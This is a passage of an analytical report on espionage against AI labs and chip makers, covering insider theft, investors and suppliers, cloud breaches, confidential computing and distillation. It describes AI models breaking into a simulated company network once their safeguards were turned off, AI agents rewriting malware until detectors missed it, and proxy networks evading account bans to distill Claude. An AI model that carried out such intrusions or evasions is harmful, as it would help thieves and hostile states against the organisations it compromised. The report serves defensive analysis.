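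TSMC's access limits also failed. The company had rightly given Chen Wei-chieh no rights to the database, but Chen got in with a colleague's password. A login that also required the colleague's physical security key would have been harder to borrow. TSMC could also have checked which laptop each account was used on and investigated any account that regularly appeared on someone else's computer.

Many chip plants protect their production areas by banning cameras and personal phones, or by making visitors and staff cover the lenses. But TSMC's remote access let staff open secret files outside those areas. Wu showed his screen in a meeting room and Ko showed his at home, where no guard could inspect Chen Li-ming's phone. A company can close this gap by letting staff open the most sensitive files only on fixed computers in guarded rooms, although engineers fixing a fault at night would lose time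 travelling to the plant.

Employees can also get around digital controls by taking information out on paper. Some Korean electronics companies print on special paper that sets off a detector at the exit. This could stop printouts like those in the SK Hynix case, but not photographs or handwritten notes on ordinary paper. The Samsung researcher who allegedly copied 600 steps by hand would have left no upload to detect, but he would have had to keep the document open for a long time. A system that records viewing as well as copying might have flagged this.

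Some Taiwanese chip companies keep records in that much detail. In another trade secret case, a company told a court that an employee had prepared to open a presentation at 7:45 one evening and viewed page 24 a minute later, according to a ruling published by Taiwan's Judicial Yuan. The company also limited access to staff who needed the information and had employees sign confidentiality contracts. Such contracts help to prove that a company took the reasonable steps the law requires to protect its secret, though they do not physically stop anyone from taking it.

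Of these measures, monitoring has the best results in the known cases. TSMC uncovered both the 2-nanometre thefts and the deputy manager's copies through internal investigations. It reported its suspicions in the 2-nanometre case on 8 July 2025, about 23 months after Wu had opened his laptop for Chen Li-ming. That is four months longer than Google took to find Ding's first uploads. TSMC's account logs also became evidence in court, and were especially useful because Chen Li-ming had deleted messages and Chen Wei-chieh had replaced his phone and work computer.

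The deputy manager's case ended better because TSMC recovered the documents before anyone transferred them. But he had allegedly taken them home to study, and recovering them could not erase anything he had learned. Monitoring also covers only information that passes through a company's systems, so it could not have stopped Samsung's former engineers from using what they remembered to solve problems at CXMT.

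Restrictions on where engineers can work next address that problem directly, but usually for a short time. In 2024 a Seoul court ordered a former SK Hynix researcher to stop working for the American memory maker Micron or pay 10 million won a day. He had agreed to a two-year ban when he left in 2022, and only about five months of it remained when the court ruled. Courts limit such bans because engineers need to earn a living from their skills. A chip maker can ask for a longer ban if it pays the engineer for that time, but a foreign employer that wants someone with ten years of experience can still wait for a two-year ban to end.

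## How startups and suppliers become a way in

An investor or buyer can gain access to a startup's whole team, code and records through an ordinary contract, whereas a chip maker that hires a rival's engineer gains one person's experience. A hacker can also get a larger company's information by breaking into a small supplier that holds it.

A startup with a dozen staff may have a technique worth millions but nobody working full-time on security. It has to reveal something about the technique to convince investors and customers that the technique works. It may also have only a few months' money left, which makes a generous offer from an unfamiliar investor hard to refuse.

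### Investors, partners and customers

Investors normally check a startup's claims before they commit money, a process called due diligence. They may begin with a short presentation, then ask for test results, a call with the engineers and a look at the code. Each request is reasonable, but by the last one the founder has spent weeks on the deal and may have turned other investors away. An investor that then withdraws keeps everything it has learned.

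Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, described a similar case in July 2022. Smith's Harlow, a British precision engineering firm, agreed in 2017 to transfer technology in three stages to a Chinese company, Futures Aerospace. Futures paid £3 million for the first stage, received more of the firm's know-how and then abandoned the deal. Smith's Harlow went into administration in 2020. McCallum presented this as part of a Chinese state effort, but buyers also abandon deals for commercial reasons.

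An investor may take a minority stake and negotiate a board seat or information rights, which entitle it to regular reports. It would learn little about how a model works from sales figures, but hearing the board discuss failed experiments might save a competitor months of work. In 2017 the New York Times reported that Neurala, a Boston AI startup that had worked with the US Air Force, got little response from the American military when it needed money, and took some from an investment firm with Chinese state backing. The case is good evidence of how a startup comes to accept such money, but it is not evidence of theft. Neurala said it had kept its source code from the investor, and nobody has shown otherwise.

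A joint venture is a company that two others own together, usually with at least one of them contributing technology. At a House hearing in June 2026, the Democratic representative Ro Khanna said American manufacturers had had to give up intellectual property this way to enter the Chinese market (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The train makers Bombardier, Kawasaki, Siemens and Alstom each formed a joint venture with one of two Chinese state-owned companies. According to *The Threat*, a page for investors by Britain's National Protective Security Authority, Chinese firms had allegedly started making high-speed trains with the foreign technology within three years, and later sold the trains abroad in breach of their licences.

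The chip industry has a clearer example of a lawful transfer. In 2016 the American chip designer AMD, which was losing money, licensed processor designs to joint ventures with a Chinese partner for $293 million plus royalties. The ventures were soon selling processors in China that were based on AMD's design. AMD said it had followed the law and kept US officials informed. In 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted American exports to the partner and the ventures, but they already had the designs.

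Customers can also get close to a supplier's engineers. A large company might offer a startup a paid pilot, then ask for technical documents or a copy of the software to run on its own machines. A startup that depends on this one customer will find it hard to refuse. American Superconductor, which supplied control software for wind turbines, depended in this way on Sinovel, a Chinese turbine maker. Sinovel recruited an employee of the firm's Austrian subsidiary to copy the source code, and could then run its turbines without paying for the software. US prosecutors charged Sinovel with stealing trade secrets rather than economic espionage, and a jury convicted it. American Superconductor lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs, according to City Security Magazine's *How secure innovation can protect emerging technology companies*.

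There is much less evidence against competitions and accelerators (short programmes that offer startups money and advice). Some Chinese city governments hold startup competitions abroad and offer the winners money to open a business in the city. Contestants have to describe their products to judges they may know little about, but they would tell most investors the same things. There seems to be no well-documented case of a state obtaining an AI firm's secrets this way.

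Buying a struggling company gives the new owner far more access. Shares in Imagination Technologies, a British designer of graphics processors, collapsed in 2017 after Apple, its largest customer, said it would stop using the company's designs. Canyon Bridge, an investment firm with Chinese state funding, then bought Imagination for £550 million. In 2020 the state investor behind Canyon Bridge tried to put several representatives on Imagination's board, but dropped the plan after British politicians objected. A foreign owner may therefore seek more control years after the purchase, when officials are no longer examining the deal.

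### What foreign-investment review catches and misses

Canyon Bridge had turned to Imagination just after President Trump blocked it from buying Lattice, an American chip designer. Trump acted on the advice of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury. CFIUS can impose conditions on a foreign purchase or recommend that the president block it. To avoid a second American review, Imagination sold its US processor business separately. Britain's National Security and Investment Act, which gives ministers wider powers over such deals, did not come into force until 2022.

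A 2018 law also lets CFIUS review small stakes in firms that work on "critical technologies". The investor must gain a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in decisions about the technology. The two countries' rules now apply roughly as follows:

| Foreign investor's or customer's deal | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of a whole AI company | CFIUS can review it | The buyer must notify the government if the company does certain kinds of AI work |
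| 10 percent stake with a board seat | CFIUS can review it if the company works on a critical technology | No duty to notify, but ministers can intervene if the investor gains material influence |
| 10 percent stake with no technical information and no say | Outside review | Usually outside review |
| Licence to use a technique | Usually outside review | Ministers can intervene |
| Talks that end without a deal | Outside review | Outside review |
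| Ordinary customer contract | Outside review | Usually outside review |

In July 2022, Britain used its power over licences to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. American officials would have had to rely mainly on export controls in such a case.

Foreign-investment review works best against a buyer who wants control of a company that officials already consider important. It does nothing about an investor who asks for the code and then never invests, because there is no investment to review. The American definition of a critical technology also depends largely on export-control lists, which may not include a new training method. A foreign company can invest through a fund with American managers, so officials may not realise there is anything to examine.

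Governments can sometimes undo a completed deal. Feith's *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* recounts how President Biden in 2024 ordered the sale of a Chinese-owned cryptocurrency mine within a mile of an American nuclear missile base, after CFIUS found that its equipment could help with spying. Although officials can have equipment removed from a site, they cannot make an investor forget a training method, so reviews of investments in AI startups have to happen before the investor sees anything important.

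### What former officials told Congress

On 21 July 2026 four former officials discussed threats to the United States with the House Intelligence Committee. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had fallen far behind because the campaign against terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spying in American companies. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the targets now include many private companies.

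The fourth witness, Seth Jones, once worked for US Special Operations Command. His written testimony, *25 Years After 9/11*, is mostly about missiles, drones and sabotage and has little on AI firms, but it includes a proposal that could help small companies. Jones suggests that fusion centres, where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence, should also work on state-sponsored threats. They could then take on suspicious business activity that is too small for a federal investigation. Some states are already building counterintelligence capabilities "in the absence of federal action", according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford Opens Full Committee Hearing to Examine States on the Frontlines* (2026), which describes a hearing six days earlier. Jones told the July hearing that many states were not well equipped for the work.

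The witnesses agreed across party lines that private firms need more help, but Defense One reports no new case of theft from an AI company in their remarks. Their testimony is therefore better evidence of a gap in government help than of how often spies succeed. As an example of that gap, Defense One reports that the White House has ordered the FBI and intelligence agencies to protect quantum research from foreign spying. It has also told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but has set up no comparable counterintelligence framework for it.

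The committee heard much more about startups at a later hearing, on 2 September. David Feith, a former State Department official now at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, said a startup can cross a "counterintelligence threshold" within six months, for instance when a prototype suddenly works. The federal government has no systematic way to notice this. Officials often find out only when the company wins a defence contract, discovers an intruder or has trouble with an insider. Feith said China actively looks for such companies and targets them through investors, research partners, suppliers and customers, as well as through hacking and recruitment.

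Under one proposal, government help would increase as a company becomes more important. The government would start by offering threat intelligence, a named contact, voluntary security assessments and advice on foreign investors. Binding obligations would come only with classified information or sensitive contracts. The voluntary part seems cheap and useful, since a founder who receives a suspicious offer may not know whom to call. Choosing which companies to help would be harder, because a startup may matter most for a result it has told nobody about. A government list of promising firms would also be valuable to a spy.

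### Suppliers to the large labs

A foreign intelligence service that cannot get into a frontier lab may find some of the same information at one of its suppliers. Labs rely on cloud providers, data-labelling firms, contractors and a great deal of software they did not write. A labelling firm, for example, receives instructions on what the lab considers a good answer, which reveal what the lab is trying to improve.

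A careless supplier can expose an AI lab's know-how without anyone breaking in. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, one of the largest data-labelling firms, kept instructions for projects with Google, Meta and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open. Scale AI then restricted access. The documents were meant for thousands of freelance contractors, who need instructions quickly and often work for only a few weeks. A supplier can give each contractor a separate login, but that takes more effort than sending everyone a link.

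Labs also worry about who owns their suppliers. When Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, OpenAI and Google moved to end or reduce their work with the company. Meta and Scale are both American, and Meta's shares carried no votes, but OpenAI and Google still did not want to reveal details of their training plans to a firm in which a competitor held such a large stake. A foreign investor in a small data-labelling firm could cause the same problem and attract much less attention.

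The most serious supplier breach of 2026 with a known connection to frontier labs was at Mercor, a training-data firm. In March a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. The code collected login credentials from computers that installed it. According to Nolan, developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, and the malicious code was online for a matter of hours. At two million downloads a day, three hours would mean about 250,000 downloads, although automated systems make many of them and often install older versions. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

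Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. In June, Mercor (2026) said it had finished its investigation and that the effect on customer information was "very limited", because many customers operate on their own platforms. It also said that every frontier lab had since increased its work with the company.

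Mercor has a commercial reason to reassure its customers, but outside specialists, including Google's Mandiant, helped with the investigation. Mercor gave each customer its own findings, so the labs know more than the public does, and their decision to send more work is some evidence that the losses were modest. "Very limited" losses could still include a few damaging documents, though nobody has publicly shown that a lab's training methods leaked.

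No state appears to have been involved. Both groups have used stolen data for extortion, and their victims seem to have been whoever installed the compromised software. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) also tracks an investigation at the data company Databricks and the release of data from the drug maker AstraZeneca. A foreign intelligence service could still buy what criminals steal, or download it once they publish it, without taking part in the theft.

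Most suppliers know less about training than Mercor does. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that a breach at Mixpanel, which measured how people used OpenAI's website, had exposed some business customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations. The hackers did not obtain model weights or conversations, but they could use the customer details to write convincing phishing emails. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel after the breach.

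### What a small firm can do

A startup cannot afford a frontier lab's security team, so it has to decide what most needs protecting. The free *Secure Innovation* guides, which began in Britain, take this approach. The *Secure Innovation Companies Booklet* (2023), which NPSA wrote with the National Cyber Security Centre, is for startups and growing businesses. The intelligence agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) jointly adopted the guidance in October 2024, according to *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups* (2024), a release from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

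NPSA's *Secure Innovation for investors* sets out a three-step method: identify the company's most valuable assets, assess the risks to them and put proportionate protection in place. For an AI startup, these assets might be only a training recipe, a dataset and the passwords to its cloud account. A founder can identify them by asking what would let a competitor skip the company's last year of work. The startup can then restrict them to the people who need them and leave most of its other files open to all staff.

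A startup can reveal its technique to an investor in stages. At a first meeting, the investor needs to know what the product does and how well it performs, which the startup can show by running the investor's test questions on its own computers. Once the startup has checked the investor and both sides have signed a confidentiality agreement, it can explain the general approach. If the investor insists on seeing the code, an independent expert whom both sides trust can inspect it and report whether it works as claimed, without giving the investor a copy. Some investors will refuse to wait, so a startup short of money may have to accept more risk.

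NPSA's *Secure Innovation Investors Summary* asks whether a startup checks all its prospective partners, including suppliers and collaborators. Checking an investor means tracing its chain of owners and asking whose money it invests. The founder can also call other startups in which the investor holds shares and ask what information it requested. A fund's refusal to name its backers proves little, because many funds promise them confidentiality. The startup can still take the money and leave technical information out of the contract, as Neurala said it had done.

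NPSA also suggests that investors write security requirements into their funding agreements. Most investors want to protect the value of their shares, and a founder is more likely to spend time on security if funding depends on it. These requirements give no protection when the investor is seeking the secrets.

A startup can limit suppliers' access to what their work requires. It can give a contractor an account that expires at the end of the project, and replace real customer records with invented ones for testing. It can also wait a few days before installing a new version of open-source software, unless the update fixes an urgent flaw. Waiting even one day would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM code. After the breach, Mercor audited all the outside software it uses and began replacing its passwords and access keys regularly, which limits how long a stolen one works.

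Even simple measures take time that founders would rather spend on their product. Britain is therefore paying part of the cost of security reviews for up to 500 young technology firms, according to NPSA's *Secure Innovation*. American founders have less official support, as the US government no longer updates ODNI's *Secure Innovation*, its archived page for the same guidance.

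## Break-ins at networks and cloud providers

A lab that rents computing power has to run its model on the cloud provider's machines. A hacker who breaks into the provider may therefore be able to reach the model without breaking into the lab's own network.

### What the host of a model can reach

A cloud provider owns the servers, storage and network that a lab rents. It also runs the software that divides each machine among customers, and often the identity system that controls who can access what. Labs can encrypt their weights in storage, but the provider can still read them if it holds the key. To run the model, an ordinary server must load the decrypted weights into memory, where anyone with full control of the server could copy them.

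Cloud providers can restrict their employees' access to customers' files. *Microsoft Azure Security*, a set of notes on Microsoft's cloud, lists limits that the company accepts on its own access. One, Customer Lockbox, lets a customer approve or refuse a support engineer's request to see its data. Such limits work well against curious staff, but less well against a hacker who has taken over the systems that enforce them.

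A provider may have more control over the weights when it sells a lab's model to its own customers. Amazon, for example, runs the accounts that hold the models it sells through its Bedrock service, and the models' developers cannot enter them. This stops the developers from reading what Amazon's customers type, but it also leaves Amazon to guard the weights.

Customers of the same cloud share its identity system and administrative tools, so a hacker who controls them may be able to move from one customer to another. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an attacker who compromises a provider "can quickly position itself to compromise the data or networks" of its customers. The board was a US government panel of officials and industry specialists.

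### Where the leading models run

Most leading American labs use several hosts. At the start of 2026 the main arrangements were as follows:

| Lab | Main hosts of its models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon |
| Anthropic | Amazon and Google, with Microsoft added under a deal announced in November 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Google |
| Meta | Mostly its own data centres, with some rented capacity |
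| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | Mostly its own data centres; Microsoft and Oracle also sell its Grok models |

A thief needs to break into only one of a lab's cloud providers. If each of three providers had, for illustration, a 2 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year, and the breaches were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 6 percent (1 − 0.98³). The lab might still be safer than if it built its own data centres with a much smaller security team. It can reduce the risk by keeping unreleased models with one provider and giving the others only the models they sell.

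### The stolen Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. They read the mail of the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board attributed the break-in to Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a group with ties to the Chinese state. China rejected the accusation.

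When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, the identity system issues a token, a digital pass that the email server accepts in place of a password. The system signs each token with a secret key, and the server checks the signature. Anyone with the key can make valid tokens for other people's accounts, so strong passwords and two-factor logins give no protection. The hackers had a key from 2016 that should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how the server checked tokens let them use it for business and government accounts too. The board concluded that the hackers could have entered "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

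Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after the procedure contributed to a major outage. Staff received no automatic alert that an old key was still active. The board found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked, and called the company's security culture inadequate.

The State Department discovered the break-in through an alert it had built on a detailed access log. Microsoft sold that log only with a more expensive licence, so a customer on a cheaper plan would not have had the same warning. After the State Department reported the break-in, only Microsoft could identify most of the other victims.

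Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, but by the time of the board's review in March 2024 it still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. In September 2023 it had publicly said that they probably took it from a copy of a computer's memory saved after a crash. It soon realised it had no evidence for this but did not correct the statement until March 2024. The same group had been inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, after Microsoft bought a smaller company and gave network access to an engineer whose laptop the hackers already controlled. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion was connected to the theft but has no specific evidence.

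The hackers wanted diplomats' email, and nothing suggests that they looked for AI models. The case still matters to labs because a key that signs passes for a cloud's storage or AI services could let hackers open many customers' files in the same way. Google has linked Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign in which hackers stole intellectual property from Google and tried to identify the engineers who worked on its login system. If Google is right, these hackers have pursued both company secrets and cloud logins for many years.

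### Russian hackers in Microsoft's email

Another state group broke into Microsoft's systems in late November 2023. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the American and British governments identify it as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The SVR's director had denied responsibility for an earlier campaign that both governments attributed to the service.

The group guessed the password of an old test account that had no second login factor, according to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024). From there it took over a forgotten test application that still had high-level access to Microsoft's corporate network. It used this access to read the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff, at first to find out what Microsoft knew about the group. Microsoft noticed the break-in on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began.

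That month Microsoft (2024) said it had no evidence that the hackers had reached source code, AI systems or customers' systems. By March the hackers had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of Microsoft's source code and internal systems, according to a company statement that Dissent (2024) reposted in *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard*. Microsoft still had no evidence that they had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

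Microsoft's assurance about source code therefore lasted less than two months. The company may have been honest in January, since investigators can report only what they have found. But its assurance about AI systems comes from the same early statement and deserves similar caution.

### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft has moved its signing keys into hardware security modules, devices that sign tokens without revealing the key, and now replaces the keys automatically. It has also moved the signing service for consumer accounts to machines that use confidential computing, which keeps memory encrypted, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). By November 2025 it had done the same for about 95 percent of the machines that sign tokens for business accounts.

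These changes make it much harder to steal a key and use it elsewhere for weeks. A hacker who took over the signing service could still use it to sign false tokens, but only until Microsoft removed the intruder. Microsoft says its current rules would require a second login factor on a test account like the one the Russians entered. It has also given more customers the kind of detailed logs that the State Department had to pay extra for.

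Progress on the wider programme is harder to judge. In April 2025, Microsoft described five of its 28 objectives as nearly complete and reported significant progress on 11 more, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their target and three as nearly complete, with significant progress on 12 more. The number finished or nearly finished rose only from five to six in 15 months, but Microsoft revises its objectives as threats change, so the two counts may not cover the same work. Microsoft also grades its own progress. The Trump administration dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board's members in January 2025, before they could check the results.

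### No public case of stolen frontier weights

No well-documented public case shows anyone taking a frontier model's weights from a cloud provider. This is somewhat reassuring, because such a large file should be easier to notice leaving than a batch of emails, especially if the lab caps how much data can leave. But a theft could still go undetected, and the thief would have no reason to announce it. Microsoft did not notice the use of its own stolen key. It also kept standard logs for only 30 days, so the board heard that the email break-in might have begun earlier than the records showed.

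In the closest documented attempt, the attacker sought access to a model, not its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The hacker tried more than a dozen ways to use a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all of them failed. The hacker did steal access keys from an AI supplier, which let the hacker run other models at the supplier's expense.

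### What AI does to the cost of an attack

Breaking into a well-defended network used to take skilled people weeks of work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how much of this work a model can now do alone. It spent five months building Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network followed many recommended security practices and had no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

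The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

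RAND's weakest grade of attacker has a budget of $1,000, which would pay for almost six runs at the median price. That comparison leaves out the cost of choosing a target, setting up servers to attack from and obtaining a model without safeguards. It still suggests that skilled labour may soon be a much smaller part of the cost of some attacks.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real break-in. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion. A setup error in a router let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip its outer defences. AISI had turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest security updates.

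The simulated network also used no cloud services, which AISI called unusual. Both Microsoft break-ins depended on weaknesses in cloud accounts and logins. The test is therefore strong evidence that models can attack a company's internal network without human help, but only indirect evidence about attacks on a cloud provider.

Progress has been fast. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier simulation, a small and weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the task would take a person 20 hours. A better setup or a human guiding the model could improve on the December results. A state that stole the weights of such a model could also use it to make its next theft easier.

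### State hackers who already use AI

In December 2026 US officials said that hackers tied to China were probably behind several recent breaches of government networks, including systems used by the CIA and the FBI. Constantin (2026), summarising a New York Times report in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, writes that the hackers used an AI tool called Artex. A Chinese engineer had released Artex that summer for defending networks, and hackers adapted it. It has no model of its own and uses outside models to automate steps that people used to carry out.

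The officials were more confident in the attribution than a month earlier, but it is still a judgement, and it was not clear how serious the breaches were. The Chinese Embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Beijing denies such allegations, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

Artex typically tries known flaws that the victim has not yet fixed, so installing updates promptly should stop many of its attacks. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that develops offensive hacking tools, said users of such tools gain speed but give up stealth and depth. That trade-off may suit a hacker who wants to enter many agencies quickly, but it suits a thief less well if copying a large model means staying unnoticed for weeks.

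Anthropic's September report describes in more detail how hackers divide the work with AI. One Russian-speaking group, which Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When a security product detected the group's malicious software, AI agents rewrote the software until it went undetected. Hackers used to have to replace a detected tool by hand, which gave defenders time.

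The report also describes Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who used Claude to search network equipment for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. Anthropic calls their work espionage, but says their hands-on break-ins mostly targeted organisations inside China, so their relationship to the Chinese state is hard to judge.

In a criminal case in the same report, hackers went from one stolen developer login to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. Microsoft took about seven weeks to notice the Russian hackers in its email. A lab facing an attacker who could take control within hours would need systems that block suspicious accounts automatically, because a security team that reviews alerts the next morning would be too late.

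Anthropic can see only what hackers do with its own models, and it chose notable cases instead of typical ones. It also has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant. Hackers can avoid this kind of monitoring by running a model themselves. Google found hackers linked to China installing AI models on cloud networks they had broken into, which made their activity harder to detect, according to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026).

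It is uncertain how well the labs could withstand such attackers. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that the labs were at or just below security level 3 on RAND's five-level scale, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Level 3 is meant to stop attackers like a ten-person professional group, which is much less capable than a leading state's best teams. Reuters could not verify the report, and Anthropic said RAND made its assessment without access to the company's systems.

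### How confidential computing works

Ordinary encryption protects weights while a server stores or sends them, but not while the model runs. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap, so that a lab can use a provider's machines without trusting its staff or most of its software. A lab could use it in five steps:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a server that the cloud provider does not control. It also records a fingerprint of the software it wants to run, a short number calculated from the exact code.
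2. A processor at the provider starts a protected environment and encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The provider's own software sees only scrambled data.
3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the chip's maker built in. Engineers call this signed proof an attestation.
4. The lab's key server checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the one on record and makes sure that the proof is new, not a copy of an old one.
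5. If every check succeeds, the key server sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment. The software there decrypts the weights and runs the model.

If a hacker inside the provider added a line of code to copy the weights, the code's fingerprint would change and the key server would not send the key. Frontier models run on many graphics processors, so these need the same protection as the main processor. Nvidia has offered it since the H100, which went on sale in 2022.

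The method gives no protection if the approved software has a flaw that lets data out. A hacker who took over the lab's key server could also approve malicious software. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could attach a device costing under $1,000 to its memory and extract the keys that sign the proofs. A provider's technicians have that access, so a lab still depends on guards, cameras and staff checks at the data centre.

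Microsoft uses confidential computing on a large scale to protect its signing machines, but this guards login keys, not model weights. In 2025 Google began to let customers run its Gemini models on their own Nvidia servers, using confidential computing to hide the weights from the customer and the customer's questions from Google. In June of that year Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published design principles for running models this way, but the publication does not show that Anthropic does so for Claude.

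There is little public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI protect their main models with confidential computing on every cloud that hosts them. Anthropic says it limits what it publishes about its security to keep information from attackers, so it may use more confidential computing than outsiders can see.

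## Copying a model's abilities through its answers

Encryption can hide a model's weights from the company that hosts them, but a lab has to show the model's answers to its customers. A competitor can therefore collect those answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. Researchers call the stronger model the "teacher" and the model that learns from it the "student".

### How a student learns from a teacher

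The developer usually starts with a student that already handles language well, often an open-weight model. The developer writes thousands of questions in the area it wants to improve, sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and removes bad ones, such as code that fails its tests. It then trains the student on the remaining questions and answers, much as in pretraining, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

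The student assigns some probability p to each word of the teacher's answer. Training raises p by reducing a penalty of −ln p, which is about 2.3 when p is 10 percent and 0.7 when it is 50 percent. The student learns more from each word if the developer can also see the probabilities the teacher gave to the alternatives. Suppose the teacher gave "car" a 50 percent chance and "vehicle" 45 percent. A student trained only on "car" does not learn that "vehicle" was almost as likely. Labs usually hide most of these probabilities from customers, so outsiders mainly work with the text.

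The teacher's reasoning is particularly useful because it gives the student an example of every step in solving a mathematics problem, for instance. The student would learn little about how to solve the next problem from the answer alone. A developer can also ask the teacher to write exercises or grade the student's attempts. The developer can then use the grades as scores in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and adjusts towards what scored well.

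Distillation can take little data. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used those to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The example comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents.

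Distillation works best for skills visible in the answers, such as writing code in a certain style or solving a familiar kind of problem. It does not reveal the teacher's weights, its training method or the failed experiments behind it. The student may also remain weak in areas the questions did not cover, and it can pick up the teacher's mistakes. A developer that relies on copying will need a new teacher whenever it wants to improve further. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

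### A standard technique, used without permission

AI labs distill their own models, and American university researchers used the technique to train early open models, such as Stanford's Alpaca, on the outputs of commercial ones. The current dispute is about copying without permission. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic restrict such copying by competitors in their terms, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

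Chinese developers can get around this through proxy services, which open many accounts under false details and resell access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one such network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

In a February post, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 per account.

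| Lab accused | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought | Evidence Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers, image analysis | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
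| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools | Request data, infrastructure, timing that matched its published product plans |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three labs, for about 1 percent. The totals are a poor measure of how much each lab gained. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are 30 times the number of answers the Shanghai researchers selected.

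Anthropic attributed all three campaigns with "high confidence", partly because other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Links to named employees are much better evidence than an internet address, which a proxy can disguise. But Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check how many of the 16 million exchanges it traced to named employees. It also has a stake as a competitor, and it used the disclosure to argue for export controls.

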